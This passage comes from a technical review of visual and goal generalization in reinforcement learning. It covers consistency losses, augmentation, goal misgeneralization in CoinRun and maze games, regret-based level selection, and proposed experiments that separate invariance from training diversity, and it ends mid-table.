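1. An infinitely large ensemble $\bar{f}$ of infinitely wide networks, trained on all the copies made by $B$, is nearly invariant to the whole of $G$. Its outputs satisfy $|\bar{f}(s) - \bar{f}(g \cdot s)| \le \kappa\, C(s)$, where $C(s)$ doesn't depend on $g$ and $\kappa$ is the same measure of coverage as in the bound on return.
2. The average of $M$ networks differs from the infinite ensemble by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$.
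3. If the game is smooth enough, small errors in the action cost only a small amount of return.

Coverage produces invariance in the first step. If training includes every transformation, $\kappa$ is zero and the infinite ensemble is exactly invariant. The inequality holds throughout training, even before the networks have learned anything, so the guarantee of good play has to come from the other assumptions, such as copying an agent that is optimal on its training levels.

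The evidence of invariance in real networks is indirect. Denser coverage and larger ensembles raised the robot arm's return, but return doesn't measure whether the outputs for rotated copies of a state became more alike.

The Four Rooms experiments make the inference weaker. Handling new levels in this gridworld doesn't appear to require learning any symmetry, yet ensembles of ten copies still did better than single copies, and more varied data still helped. The ensembles' training return was 0.92 with all three datasets, so how well they learned the training levels can't explain why those trained on more varied data did better on unseen ones. An ensemble trained on data from Explore-Go's varied starting points also outperformed the original agent on unseen levels, though it required about 12% more environment steps. Weltevrede and colleagues note that the benefits go well beyond learning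 a group symmetry, and mention general regularization and fewer false patterns as possible causes. Since the same two changes help where the theorem's invariance is absent, their success on the robot arm doesn't show how much of the gain there came from invariance.

### Clean observations, altered training images

More recent work applies consistency losses to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The model's encoder turns each image $x_t$ into a short list of numbers $z_t$, and its dynamics network $d$ predicts $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and the action. The agent uses these predictions to imagine several steps ahead before choosing what to do. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung et al., 2026) points out that planning this way makes visual changes more harmful, because an error in the first encoding grows as the agent feeds each prediction into the next.

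VIGOR trains on observations from a clean environment, but the agent doesn't only see clean images. In every batch, half the images get a small random shift, and the other half get the shift plus a strong alteration that overlays another picture. Two losses then push toward invariance. One rolls the model forward from these images and penalizes the distance

$$\big\| d(\hat{z}_t, a_t) - z^{w}_{t+1} \big\|^2,$$

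where $\hat{z}_t$ starts from the mixed batch and $z^{w}_{t+1}$ is the encoding of the lightly shifted next image. The other penalizes differences between the encodings of a lightly and a strongly altered copy of the same frame.

Park and colleagues tested the agents on seven kinds of visual change without any adaptation. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, VIGOR's mean return was 778, compared with 599 for TD-MPC2, the planning algorithm it extends, and 752 for the next best method. On four simulated manipulation tasks from Robosuite, VIGOR scored 132, compared with 40 for TD-MPC2 and 92 for the next best method.

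An ablation on two tasks from each set is more informative because it changes the losses but keeps the same kinds of augmentation. The exception is the last row, which keeps the losses and removes the strong alteration.

| Version | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Without the encoder loss | 770.2 | 211.0 |
| Without the dynamics loss | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| Without either loss | 626.5 | 79.2 |
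| Small shifts only | 690.2 | 113.4 |

Adding VIGOR's two losses tripled return on the Robosuite tasks with the same augmentations, so more varied images can't explain its advantage there. But the losses also depend on that variety, since the agent trained with only small shifts did less than half as well as the full version. The losses might have helped by making the policy invariant or by keeping training stable despite the strong augmentations, and scores under visual change don't separate the two effects. Stability is a serious concern here, since strongly augmenting every image cut return on the Control Suite tasks to 48% of VIGOR's.

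As direct evidence, Park and colleagues plotted imagined trajectories from VIGOR and TD-MPC2 in two dimensions for a walking task with recoloured backgrounds. VIGOR's trajectories stayed close together across difficulty levels, while TD-MPC2's scattered. This suggests that VIGOR's encodings and predictions were less sensitive to the background, but a two-dimensional plot can distort distances and doesn't show how much the chosen actions changed.

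Park and colleagues also replaced the overlay with two other strong alterations, one that changes textures and one that removes parts of the image's frequency spectrum. Both versions still generalized well on three tasks, though the overlay did better than the texture change. They conclude that the consistency losses drive robustness, not the choice of augmentation. This seems right only within limits, because all three alterations, and the tests on which VIGOR does well, change how a scene looks from a fixed viewpoint. VIGOR still has difficulty when the camera rotates. Its invariance extends to new changes in appearance but hasn't been shown to extend to a different kind of change.

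### Robots that have to know where the camera is

*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) addresses viewpoint changes by adding data. The robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, so the results are more relevant to learned invariance than to Procgen. The vision network trains on the demonstrations and on still images of scenes from many viewpoints, with different lighting and clutter. These images are much easier to produce than demonstrations because nobody has to operate the robot or simulate physics.

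The main extra loss is contrastive. It pulls together the features of two images that show the same state, and pushes apart the features of two images that show different states until they are at least a set distance from each other. Without the second part, a network could minimize the loss by giving every image the same features.

With co-training, success rates across changes of viewpoint, lighting and clutter averaged about 40% higher than with plain imitation. Part of this gain depends on how the robot uses the data. When Yang and colleagues added the same large robot dataset, DROID, to both methods, success from new viewpoints was roughly 20% to 30% with plain imitation, but 60% on one task and 70% on another with co-training.

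It is less clear that the features became invariant. Adding the auxiliary losses raised success from new viewpoints by 25 percentage points, but one of those losses trains the network to work out how the camera moved between two images, which requires its features to retain information about the viewpoint. The correct movement of a robot's gripper doesn't depend on where the camera is, but the robot has to account for the camera's position to work out that movement from an image. So a policy can be invariant to viewpoint even if its features are not, and measuring only the features could wrongly suggest that the policy isn't invariant.

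Yang and colleagues judge invariance mostly by success rates, which in the real-world tests come from 20 trials per method. They also show examples in which the network matches an image to one of the same state from another viewpoint. The tests used new viewpoints, lighting and objects, but the training images varied in the same three ways. In simulation, a policy trained on demonstrations that included the test variations did best overall, although co-training nearly matched it on changes of colour and lighting.

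The method depended most on varied data when the viewpoint was new. With ten images per state, success from new viewpoints rose from 27% with 100 training environments to 43% with 10,000. With 10,000 environments, success rose from 38% with 5 images per state to 48% with 20, so the robot still failed about half the time even with the most varied data.

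## Can an agent trained on many levels still learn the wrong rule?

More training levels add variety only in the factors that differ between levels. In standard CoinRun, as Cobbe and colleagues designed it, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned to go right therefore earns the same return as one that has learned to reach the coin, on every level the generator can produce.

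Training on more levels doesn't help because the chance $p$ of drawing a level with the coin in the middle is zero. The coverage formula from the toy game, $1-(1-p)^N$, therefore gives zero for such levels whether the agent trains on 100 levels or all 4.3 billion.

Moving the coin changes which action is best, so the coin's position isn't a nuisance factor. An agent that always goes right is still invariant to it. Ordinary training can produce this harmful invariance, whereas in the earlier examples a designer imposed it through augmentation or a penalty.

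### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested which of the two rules agents learn. They trained PPO agents with an IMPALA network on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

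An agent that goes right will often hit the coin by accident, so its score on these levels means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw it jump against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

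Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent would run into the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the far right missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. An agent could learn to jump and dodge from the other 98,000 levels, but not which of the two rules was right.

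In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins anywhere else. Most of the test positions never occurred in training, so coverage of coin positions can't explain that success. It is better evidence that the agents had learned to go to the coin.

Partial variation worked less well in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

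### Why a test on unseen levels misses the fault

The usual test draws new levels from the generator that produced the training levels. Let $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ be a policy that goes to the coin and $\pi_{\text{right}}$ one that goes right, with equal skill at avoiding obstacles. For every context $c$ that the generator can produce,

$$R(\pi_{\text{coin}}, c) = R(\pi_{\text{right}}, c).$$

The two policies therefore have the same training return, test return and generalization gap. Testing on more levels makes the estimate of average return more precise, but none of those levels has a moved coin.

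Even a test that includes some moved coins could easily miss the problem. Suppose 2% of the test levels have the coin in a random place, and an agent completes every ordinary level but only 59% of the moved-coin levels. Its overall score is 99.2%, 0.8 points below perfect. PPO's CoinRun scores can vary by more than that between training runs. To see the problem, researchers would have to report the score on the moved-coin levels separately.

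Two further experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that a single score is not enough to tell what an agent has learned. In one, they compared the agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. In the other, they altered the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall.

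So the policy had learned to go right, and the value function had learned that being next to the end wall is good. Neither had learned that the goal is the coin, but both rules work on ordinary levels.

### Which rule does an agent learn?

If two rules fit every training level equally well, the training data can't determine which one the agent learns. That depends on which rule is easier for the network and training algorithm to find. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more to it than shape.

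In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency, with shape usually influencing an agent's choice of object more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, with a new maze in every episode. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with new colours and shapes. The two studies used different objects and images, so neither result is likely to hold for every game.

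The agents' choices were consistent enough to predict. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents that trained on one object and then another still tended to favour features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's preferences considerably, so two agents can train on the same objects and still learn different rules.

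### Does varied training produce interpretable features?

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied how variety affects what a network learns to detect. They trained a network on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and looked for interpretable features, which are patterns of activity that consistently respond to something a person can name, such as a buzzsaw or an enemy. They found them mainly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers.

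These features correspond to objects, whose arrangement CoinRun's generator randomizes. The game has only a handful of small visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to have memorized particular combinations of colours. Its overall dynamics also follow a few simple rules, and the features in the later layers were hard to interpret. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level.

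To test this, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then judged eight features from each network by whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. For each number of levels, the table shows the two networks' average score and the average of all four sets of ratings.

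| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so differences in how well they learned those levels can't explain the trend. When a network was trained on only 100 levels, its features responded to irrelevant background objects and its value estimate rose smoothly, as though it had memorized how many steps were left. Raileanu and Fergus later saw the same smooth rise in Ninja.

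The ratings are weak evidence, and Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judges weren't told how many levels each network was trained on, but could sometimes guess from the value estimates. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge gave a rating of 53% and the other gave 9%.

A larger problem is that adding game levels mostly adds new layouts, so the experiment can't show that variety at one level of abstraction produces features specifically at that level. Hilton and colleagues tried adding low-level variety by generating new artwork for the game's objects and adding noise to the images. They then repeated their earlier attempt to generate pictures that strongly activate particular neurons, which had produced only clouds of colour, and the extra variety made no noticeable difference. They suggest that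 an agent could still play well by recognizing small groups of pixels, and that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires.

The evidence that the features affect behaviour is better. When the researchers edited the network's weights to suppress its buzzsaw feature, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.4% to 12.8%. The unedited network failed 32.2% of levels for that reason when the buzzsaws were made invisible, so the network must have had ways to detect them besides that feature.

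Interpretable features still don't show which goal an agent has learned. Hilton and colleagues' network had a feature for coins even though the coin was always at the end of the level. Its value estimate once rose from 95% to 98% when, according to their analysis, it mistook a yellowish shape beside a wall for a coin. By contrast, the value estimates of Langosco and colleagues' agent barely responded to coins, though the game versions and networks were different. A policy could use a coin feature to recognize the end of the level and still run past a coin in the middle.

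### How rare can the informative levels be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training sets in which a small share of levels separates the correct goal from a wrong one. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly on it and still fall short on the correct one. An example would be a CoinRun level where an agent that simply heads right misses the coin.

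Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return may stop at this policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which rules the agent learns more easily.

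Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured the threshold in three maze games by varying $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%. They also tested agents trained on no distinguishing levels and agents trained only on distinguishing levels. In ordinary training, PPO received newly generated levels every round.

| Game | Right goal | Wrong goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
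| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner game, an agent could train on many distinguishing levels and still learn the wrong rule. Training lasted 200 million steps, or about 6,100 rounds with 256 parallel copies of the game. If each copy got one new level per round, the agent trained on about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, that came to about 16,000, and the agent still learned the wrong rule. The CoinRun agents needed no more than about 2,000 distinguishing levels, but those made up 2% of a fixed training set. Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares, so the threshold for CoinRun could be lower.

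The thresholds also depend on details of the game and the length of training. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish more prominent by encoding its position six times in the agent's observation and the cheese's only once. When they encoded each once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. In the original version, a 0.1% share of distinguishing levels was enough if training continued well beyond 200 million steps. With smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the problem than 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods.

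### Training on the levels with the most regret

These alternative methods choose levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi', c) - R(\pi, c).$$

Minimax-regret training aims to minimize a policy's largest regret on any level. An agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those levels even if they are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see the whole level, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax solution is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mixture of the allowed levels. The guarantee can be weaker in games such as CoinRun, where the agent sees only part of the level, because some regret may be unavoidable.

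They tested two practical approximations. One is a version of Prioritized Level Replay that stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of these levels. In the corner game, both methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL was given the true best return for each level, it did well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

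In most real problems, nobody knows the best possible return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved on each level, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance on a level with few chests, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there and missed the levels the agent most needed to train on.

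Choosing levels by regret also can't help if none of the levels distinguish the intended rule from the wrong one. When the original training distribution contained no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. The designers had already allowed the cheese's position to vary, and the reward was correct on the new levels. A method that could change only the walls would never have exposed the problem.

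### Counting variety one factor at a time

The number of training levels is therefore a poor measure of training diversity. A set of 100,000 standard CoinRun levels has a huge variety of layouts and a limited number of backdrops, but the coin is always in the same place relative to the end of the level. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels raises the number that are informative about the coin from zero to as many as 2,000, without changing the total.

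Counting how many values each factor takes separately isn't enough either, because two factors may always change together, as starting position and background colour did in Weltevrede and colleagues' cross-shaped game. The maze results suggest that combinations that break such a pattern must also make up a large enough share of training.

Measurements of invariance need the same care. An agent that behaves the same when the backdrop changes has learned to ignore something irrelevant, but if it also behaves the same when the coin moves from its right to its left, it has learned to ignore its goal. An agent that always goes right could therefore pass every backdrop test and still miss the coin. A low score, meaning little change in action probabilities, is good only for factors that the researcher already knows to be irrelevant.

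## What experiments would tell invariance from diversity?

An experiment that separates learned invariance from varied training has to change a nuisance factor while keeping the rest of the level fixed, or control how much of that factor the agent sees in training. The seven designs below do this and are listed from strongest to weakest. Researchers have run parts of several in reinforcement learning. For the others, the nearest examples come from imitation learning or image classification, though closer ones may exist.

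The examples use a platform game like CoinRun in which each level has a layout and a theme. The layout (the arrangement of platforms, obstacles and coin) belongs to the relevant part $z$. The theme (the artwork) is a nuisance factor $n$.

### Why a seed gives too little control

One Procgen seed sets layout, artwork and enemies together, so researchers can't vary the theme alone. They could keep four themes out of training by generating many levels, labelling the theme of each and discarding the ones with those themes. But this wouldn't give them the same layout in two themes, because a generator with billions of seeds will almost never repeat a layout by chance. Editing the generator to force a theme can change the layout too. If the program draws all its random numbers from one stream, skipping the draw that picks the theme shifts every later draw. Giving layout and theme separate seeds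 avoids this.

Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some features at random and let the researcher set others. They name Obstacle Tower, a 3D game with generated floor plans and controllable visual features, and MiniHack, where researchers can specify part of a gridworld and have the rest generated at random. Of the 55 environments in their survey, just 10 vary only what the agent observes.

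*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) exposes more than 200 settings in the generators of all 16 Procgen games, such as the number of sections in a Ninja level or the starting size of the fish in BigFish. Researchers can change these settings between episodes and record the values the generator picked, and each game step takes only about 10% longer. The settings that Tan and colleagues describe cover game mechanics, rewards, the agent's abilities, the map and game-specific features, so C-Procgen looks better suited to varying $z$ than to swapping themes. It also lacks a standard test protocol.

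*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, is well suited to testing changes in visual theme. It uses a 2D platformer with 93 settings and 34 pairs of training and test conditions. Each pair targets one aspect of appearance, such as the background, the lighting or the character's artwork, while the rules and rewards stay the same. Ordinary PPO agents often failed when the background or the image's colour and brightness changed, but handled a new character fairly well. In several tests they kept moving forward without completing the task, a failure that return alone may not reveal.

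### Compare the policy on paired levels

The paired-level test is the most direct design because it checks the definition of invariance itself. The researcher saves moments from play on unseen layouts, draws each moment in two themes, and compares the policy's action probabilities. Let $o(s, n)$ be the picture of moment $s$ in theme $n$. The measure is the average

$$D_n = \mathbb{E}_{s, n, n'}\Big[\text{JSD}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o(s, n)),\ \pi(\cdot \mid o(s, n'))\big)\Big],$$

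where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from DrAC's background test. With natural logarithms it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to about 0.69 for policies that never choose the same action.

A second average, $D_z$, measures how much the policy responds to changes that call for a different action. The researcher keeps the theme the same and makes such a change, for example by filling in a chasm. Suppose an agent at the edge of a chasm jumps with probability 0.9 in the desert theme and 0.8 in the forest theme. The divergence between the themes is about 0.01. If the probability of jumping falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the chasm disappears, the divergence is about 0.37. This agent mostly ignores the theme and responds to the chasm, whereas one that presses buttons at random would score zero on both measures. The coin needs a separate check, because an agent that always goes right could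 pass the other two.

If a method has produced invariance, $D_n$ should be lower than the baseline's even for themes that neither agent was trained on, while $D_z$ stays high. If the method only widened coverage, $D_n$ may fall for the training themes but should stay high for new ones. Better optimization alone gives no particular reason to expect $D_n$ to fall.

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that if an agent has no memory, a change in appearance can affect its return only by changing its action probabilities in some state of the game. So when $D_n$ is exactly zero in every state, the agent's return must be the same in every theme. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an upper limit on the difference in return between training and test environments that differ only in appearance. The limit rises with how much the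 agent's action probabilities diverge between the two environments. The actual difference can be much smaller, because two different actions may be equally good.

A policy can have a low average difference in actions and still fail seriously. If it acts differently in 1% of states, and those states occur independently, it will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes. Researchers should therefore report the worst cases as well as the average. They should also test both agents on the same set of saved states, drawn from both agents' play, because a better agent reaches parts of the level that a weaker one rarely sees. They should count actions that have the same effect as one action.

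DrAC's background test is the clearest example of a paired-level test in reinforcement learning, though it used layouts from training levels. Even a perfect result on such a test would show only that the agent is invariant, not how much of its gain in return comes from invariance.

### Hold out themes and combinations

Measuring return in unfamiliar themes tests that question more directly. The agent trains with four themes, then plays new layouts in those four and in four others. The researcher can also test unfamiliar combinations by giving each training layout only one theme and later showing it in the other three training themes. An invariant policy should complete about the same share of levels in each case, whereas a policy that relies on coverage should lose return when the theme is new, and perhaps also when only the combination is new.

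Return can drop on the held-out themes even if the agent has learned to ignore the theme, because some artwork may make obstacles so hard to see that even an ideal player would do worse. Training an agent on all eight themes tests for this. If that agent does equally well on both sets of four, the held-out artwork isn't harder to play.

The opposite error is also possible, because a new theme may closely resemble an old one, or a recolouring method may produce the new theme's colours. The held-out themes should therefore differ from the training themes in ways that the method's alterations can't reproduce, such as the shapes in the background. There are 70 ways to choose four themes out of eight, so researchers can also repeat the experiment with different choices.

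Laskin and colleagues ran a version of this test in reinforcement learning when they trained CoinRun agents on half of the themes and tested them on the rest. Jeen held out physical values instead. He trained agents with a simulated robot's mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1.0, between the training values, and at 2.0, outside them. This split suits factors that have a natural order. But a heavier robot may need to move differently, so success at 2.0 would show that an agent copes with new physics, not that it has learned invariance.

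### Vary layouts and themes separately

Ordinary experiments that vary the number of levels add new layouts and new themes at the same time. In a factorial design, the number of layouts and the number of themes vary separately, and an agent is trained on each combination for the same number of steps. Each layout should appear in only one theme, because otherwise going from one theme to four would also quadruple the number of levels.

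Suppose the training set has 4,000 layouts divided equally among four themes. An invariant policy, which ignores themes, can learn from all 4,000, while a policy that learns each theme separately has only 1,000 per theme. Dividing the same 4,000 layouts among more themes should therefore hurt the second policy's performance on new layouts in familiar themes but make little difference to the invariant policy's.

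The two explanations also predict different scores in held-out themes. Training on extra layouts should improve an invariant policy's scores there as much as in familiar themes. A policy that relies on coverage should benefit more from extra themes than from extra layouts, because extra themes make a held-out theme more likely to resemble one seen in training.

Both explanations also appear in a bound from *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If expected returns lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$ and the agent trains on $N$ levels, then

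$$\text{Gap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{N}\, I(Z; L)}.$$

Here $I(Z; L)$ is the mutual information between the policy's internal features and the identity of the training level, or how much the features reveal about which level the agent is on. The bound halves if the number of levels quadruples while the information stays the same, or if the information falls to a quarter on the same levels. But low mutual information is not the same as ignoring the theme, because the features can also reveal the level through its layout, which the agent needs to see.

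When training time is fixed, agents trained on more layouts also get less practice on each one. It's therefore worth training the agents with the fewest and the most layouts for longer, to check that they have finished learning.

Part of this design has been tried in robotics. Yang and colleagues varied the number of training environments and the number of images per state separately, and more of either helped robots cope with new viewpoints, lighting and clutter. Success from new viewpoints rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, which they take as a sign that viewpoint needs especially varied data. Their robots learned by imitation, however. The closest reinforcement learning example is the comparison of robots trained in eight scenes with robots trained on eight objects, but it didn't test every combination of the numbers of scenes and objects.

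In image classification, *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) used artificial images to control which invariances a network had to learn. Matching these to the invariances a new task required had a very strong effect on performance on that task, compared with the number of training images, the network's design or the choice of classes. A similar result in a game would suggest that invariance matters more than the amount of training data. However, the image result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where agents have to explore to collect their data.

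### Replace augmentation with real levels

If augmentation helps only by adding variety, real levels with the same variety should help just as much. An experiment could test this with four groups of agents. The first trains on layouts in a single theme, with augmentation that redraws them in three more. The second trains on real levels that show the same layouts in all four themes. The third trains on those four-theme levels with augmentation, and the fourth trains on the single theme without it.

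If the coverage explanation is right, the first two groups will do equally well and the third will do no better. If augmentation still helps agents that already train on the real levels, especially in held-out themes, the variety of those levels can't explain the extra gain. The exchange rate can convert the result into a number of real levels.

A tie wouldn't rule out invariance, because training on more real themes can also teach an agent to ignore them. A real level keeps its theme for a whole episode, but augmentation can show the same moment in several themes during a single update. For a fair comparison, the game would have to redraw stored moments in its real themes. How augmentation enters the algorithm also matters, because RAD's mismatch with PPO could make a useful augmentation look harmful.

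Weltevrede and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, in which symmetric poses helped no more than random ones, comes close to this design. Neither set raised average return on the training levels (1.20 without extra poses, 1.11 with symmetric ones and 1.14 with random ones), so better play on those levels can't explain the gain. But these policies were copied from a trained agent. Laskin and colleagues compared augmentation with extra levels in agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the extra levels included new layouts, which augmentation couldn't supply.

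### Compare with an agent that can't see the theme

Researchers who control the artwork can make an agent perfectly invariant to theme by drawing every training and test level in one standard theme, so the agent never sees another. If ordinary PPO completes 62% of unseen levels and PPO with the standard theme completes 70%, perfect theme invariance adds about 8 percentage points. If another method gains 15 points over ordinary PPO, part of that gain must come from something other than theme invariance.

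Applying the method to the theme-blind agent is even more informative. Any gain that remains can't come from theme invariance or from practice with more themes. If the gain disappears, it probably came from one of those two, and the held-out themes can help show which.

Removing the theme also makes the pictures simpler, so the agent may learn faster, and some of its 8-point advantage may come from that. Comparing the agents when layouts are unlimited would show how much easier the game has become. The standard theme might be unusually clear, so the researcher should try several themes.

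Kirk and colleagues describe RCAN, a robotics method that approximates this control. It learns to convert any picture of a scene into a standard version and trains the policy on the standard pictures. This improved the transfer of a grasping policy from simulation to a real robot. The pooling layer in *Impoola* is a partial version of the control for shifts in position. Geiping and colleagues ran the fullest comparison between built-in invariance and augmentation, but they used image classifiers.

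### Vary the theme in only half the layouts

An agent that has learned to ignore themes in general should do so even on layouts it has seen in only one theme. To test this, a researcher can split the training layouts into two groups, show the agent one group in four themes and the other in only one of those themes, and then test it on new layouts like those in the second group, shown in the other three themes.

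Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues asked the same question about image classifiers in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022). They used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and altered each image by rotating it, changing the brightness of its background, or making the strokes thicker or thinner. They then removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. The network was trained on many rotations of some characters and very few of others, even though rotation doesn't change the class of any character.

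Zhou and colleagues trained networks on 30 such datasets for each kind of alteration, then altered new images and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The networks were much less invariant on the smaller classes for all three alterations. The same was true when every class had the same number of original images and the larger classes differed only in having more altered copies. Invariance improved when the networks trained on the small classes more often, but it remained unequal across classes. Zhou and colleagues explain that repeating an image doesn't show the network any new rotations of it.

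Zhou and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training a second network to imitate the alterations found across the whole dataset and using it to augment the smaller classes too. With one standard training method, this raised accuracy, averaged equally over classes, from 42.2% to 50.0% for background brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness. Augmenting with the true alterations gave 44.2% and 53.6%. They suggest that the learned alterations may have done better than the true ones on brightness because the network had also learned natural variation in the characters. Some of the gain may therefore have come from extra variety and not from the invariance they set out to transfer.

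This result suggests that game-playing agents may learn to ignore themes only in situations where they saw the themes vary. But it may not carry over from classifiers to agents, because a classifier has a separate output for every class, while a platform-game agent uses the same few actions in every level and may share more of what it learns between levels.

The two groups of layouts should contain different obstacles, with chasms in one and enemies in the other. If the researcher divides the layouts at random, both groups will contain similar chasms and enemies, and an agent could succeed in the second by relying on what it practised in the first. Two more sets of agents provide reference points, one that sees every layout in four themes and one that sees every layout in a single theme. Suppose they complete 80% and 50%, respectively, of the enemy levels in the other three themes. An agent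 from the main experiment that completes 74% has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the benefit, without seeing enemies in those themes. This figure should be near zero if the benefit comes from coverage, and near 100% if the agent has learned to ignore themes in general.

A low figure would be harder to interpret. Enemies never appear in three of the themes during training, so the agent could learn that those themes mean there are no enemies. Learning this false pattern might cause a low figure even in an agent that can otherwise transfer an invariance.

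### Group test levels by distance from training

The weakest design needs no new training. The researcher measures how far each test level is from the nearest training level, groups the test levels by distance, and compares the method with the baseline in each group. Layout distance might be the share of sections that don't match, and theme distance might be the difference in colour and texture. The researcher keeps the two separate because a combined distance couldn't show whether the method had helped with new layouts or new themes.

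If a method produces theme invariance, return should no longer fall as theme distance increases, though it may still fall with layout distance. If the method widens coverage, its gain should be largest on test levels that the extra variety brings closer to the training levels, and smaller on those that remain far away. Better optimization should raise return at every distance, including zero, where the test level is a training level.

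These comparisons depend on a good measure of distance. For instance, Justesen and colleagues' two-number summary of each level didn't capture what made Zelda's human-designed levels harder for their agents. Distance can also correlate with difficulty, since long levels have more ways to differ from the training levels. Comparing levels with the same length and number of obstacles would reduce this problem but leave other differences. The robot-arm experiment has a more natural distance measure, the angle to the nearest training position, but it compared agents trained on different sets of angles rather than grouping one agent's test levels by distance.

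### A worked example with eight themes

Suppose researchers want to know why a penalty for responding differently to recoloured images helps PPO in a platform game with eight themes. They hold out four themes whose background shapes recolouring can't produce. They train agents with and without the penalty on 200, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 layouts in one, two or four of the other themes, which makes 24 conditions. Every agent trains for the same number of steps and then plays the same 1,000 new layouts in all eight themes.

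The table shows invented results for agents trained with four themes. The baseline is plain PPO, and the other columns show what the penalty might do in three cases. The divergences are for agents trained on 200 layouts.

| Invented result | Baseline | Invariance | Coverage only | Better optimization |
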